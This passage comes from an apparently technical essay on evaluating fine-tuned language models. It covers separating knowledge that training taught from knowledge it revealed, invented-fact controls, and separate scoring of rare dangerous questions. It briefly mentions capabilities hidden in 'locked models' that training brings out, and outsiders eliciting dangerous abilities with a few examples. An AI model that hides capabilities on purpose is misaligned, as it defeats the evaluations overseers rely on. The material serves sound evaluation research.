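More than half of the gain comes from the 100 questions whose answers the model trained on. Training may have taught those 55 answers or revealed them. On the rest of the test, accuracy rose from 40% to 51%. This result is cleaner, and it is the figure to report as evidence of what the weights already held. Kaplan and colleagues separate these measurements for the same reason. They use accuracy on familiar training facts to measure how well the model learned the format, accuracy on unfamiliar training facts to measure how well it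 learned new knowledge, and accuracy on held-out facts to measure how well it kept old knowledge.

If none of the test facts are in the training data, and nothing in the data helps to work them out, the 100 extra correct answers were already in the weights or came from better guessing. The net gain can also hide losses, since it would be 100 if 130 answers changed from wrong to right and 30 changed from right to wrong. The evaluator should count both kinds of change and ask each question several times, because some answers vary between attempts even without training.

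Another training set might bring out more answers, as MaybeKnown questions did for PaLM 2. An average can also hide a large gain on a rare kind of question. Donoway and colleagues point out that a rule adds to the average only in proportion to the share of the test it applies to. If 2% of the questions concern a dangerous subject, a model that goes from answering none of them correctly to answering all of them correctly gains only 2 percentage points overall, so the evaluator should report the score on those questions separately.

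A control with invented facts makes both results easier to interpret. The evaluator makes up 200 facts that no model could have learned beforehand and matches them to the real facts in question type and mix of answers. Half go into the training data, and the other half appear only in the test.

Accuracy on the invented facts held out of training measures how often the model guesses correctly. If it rises from 3% before fine-tuning to 8% afterwards, better guessing accounts for at most about 5 points of the 20-point gain, and the remaining 15 must have another cause.

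The share of invented facts that the model learns in training measures how much the run can teach it. In the table above, the model got 60 of the trained real facts wrong before fine-tuning and 55 of those right afterwards, assuming it still got all the others right. Suppose it learned 20% of the invented facts. If it had known none of the 60 real facts, a run of this strength would have taught it about 12, so the weights probably held some trace of at least 43. If it learned 90% of the invented facts, the run could have taught it 54 of the 60, and the evaluator can conclude nothing about what it knew before.

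This comparison assumes that invented facts are as hard to learn as real facts that the model lacks. Gekhman and colleagues avoided invented facts because they doubted this. The assumption is especially doubtful when the model partly knows a fact. A model that already knows that Benedict is in Minnesota has fewer counties to choose from, so it may learn "Hubbard County" faster than an invented location. The evaluator would then count the whole answer as revealed, although training had taught the model the county. Invented names that resemble real ones may also disrupt facts the model already knew, so the evaluator should use only a few and compare the held-out scores with and without them.

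A second copy of the model, trained only on invented facts, can show why the held-out score rose. If it also reaches 60% on the real questions, the real training answers added nothing, and the gain came from learning the format or from attempting more questions. If it reaches 52%, up to 8 points may come from practice at recalling real facts. The true figure could be lower because training on unfamiliar facts can itself reduce the score.

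For a test of skill, such as arithmetic or programming, the invented facts still show how strong the training was, but they can't show whether the model learned the skill from the 200 examples. To find that out, the evaluator needs a comparison model that lacks the skill and some test cases where the likely shortcuts fail.

Sometimes the evaluator doesn't need to know where the gain came from. If the worry is that an outsider with 200 examples could get the model to do something dangerous, the fine-tuned model's 60% is the relevant result, whether training taught the ability or revealed it. The source matters for predicting what happens next. If the ability was already there, fewer examples might have been enough, a prompt alone might work, and training on one dangerous task might bring out others, as it did in Greenblatt and Roger's locked models. If training taught isolated facts, an outsider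 would already need each fact to teach it, so the model adds little to the danger.
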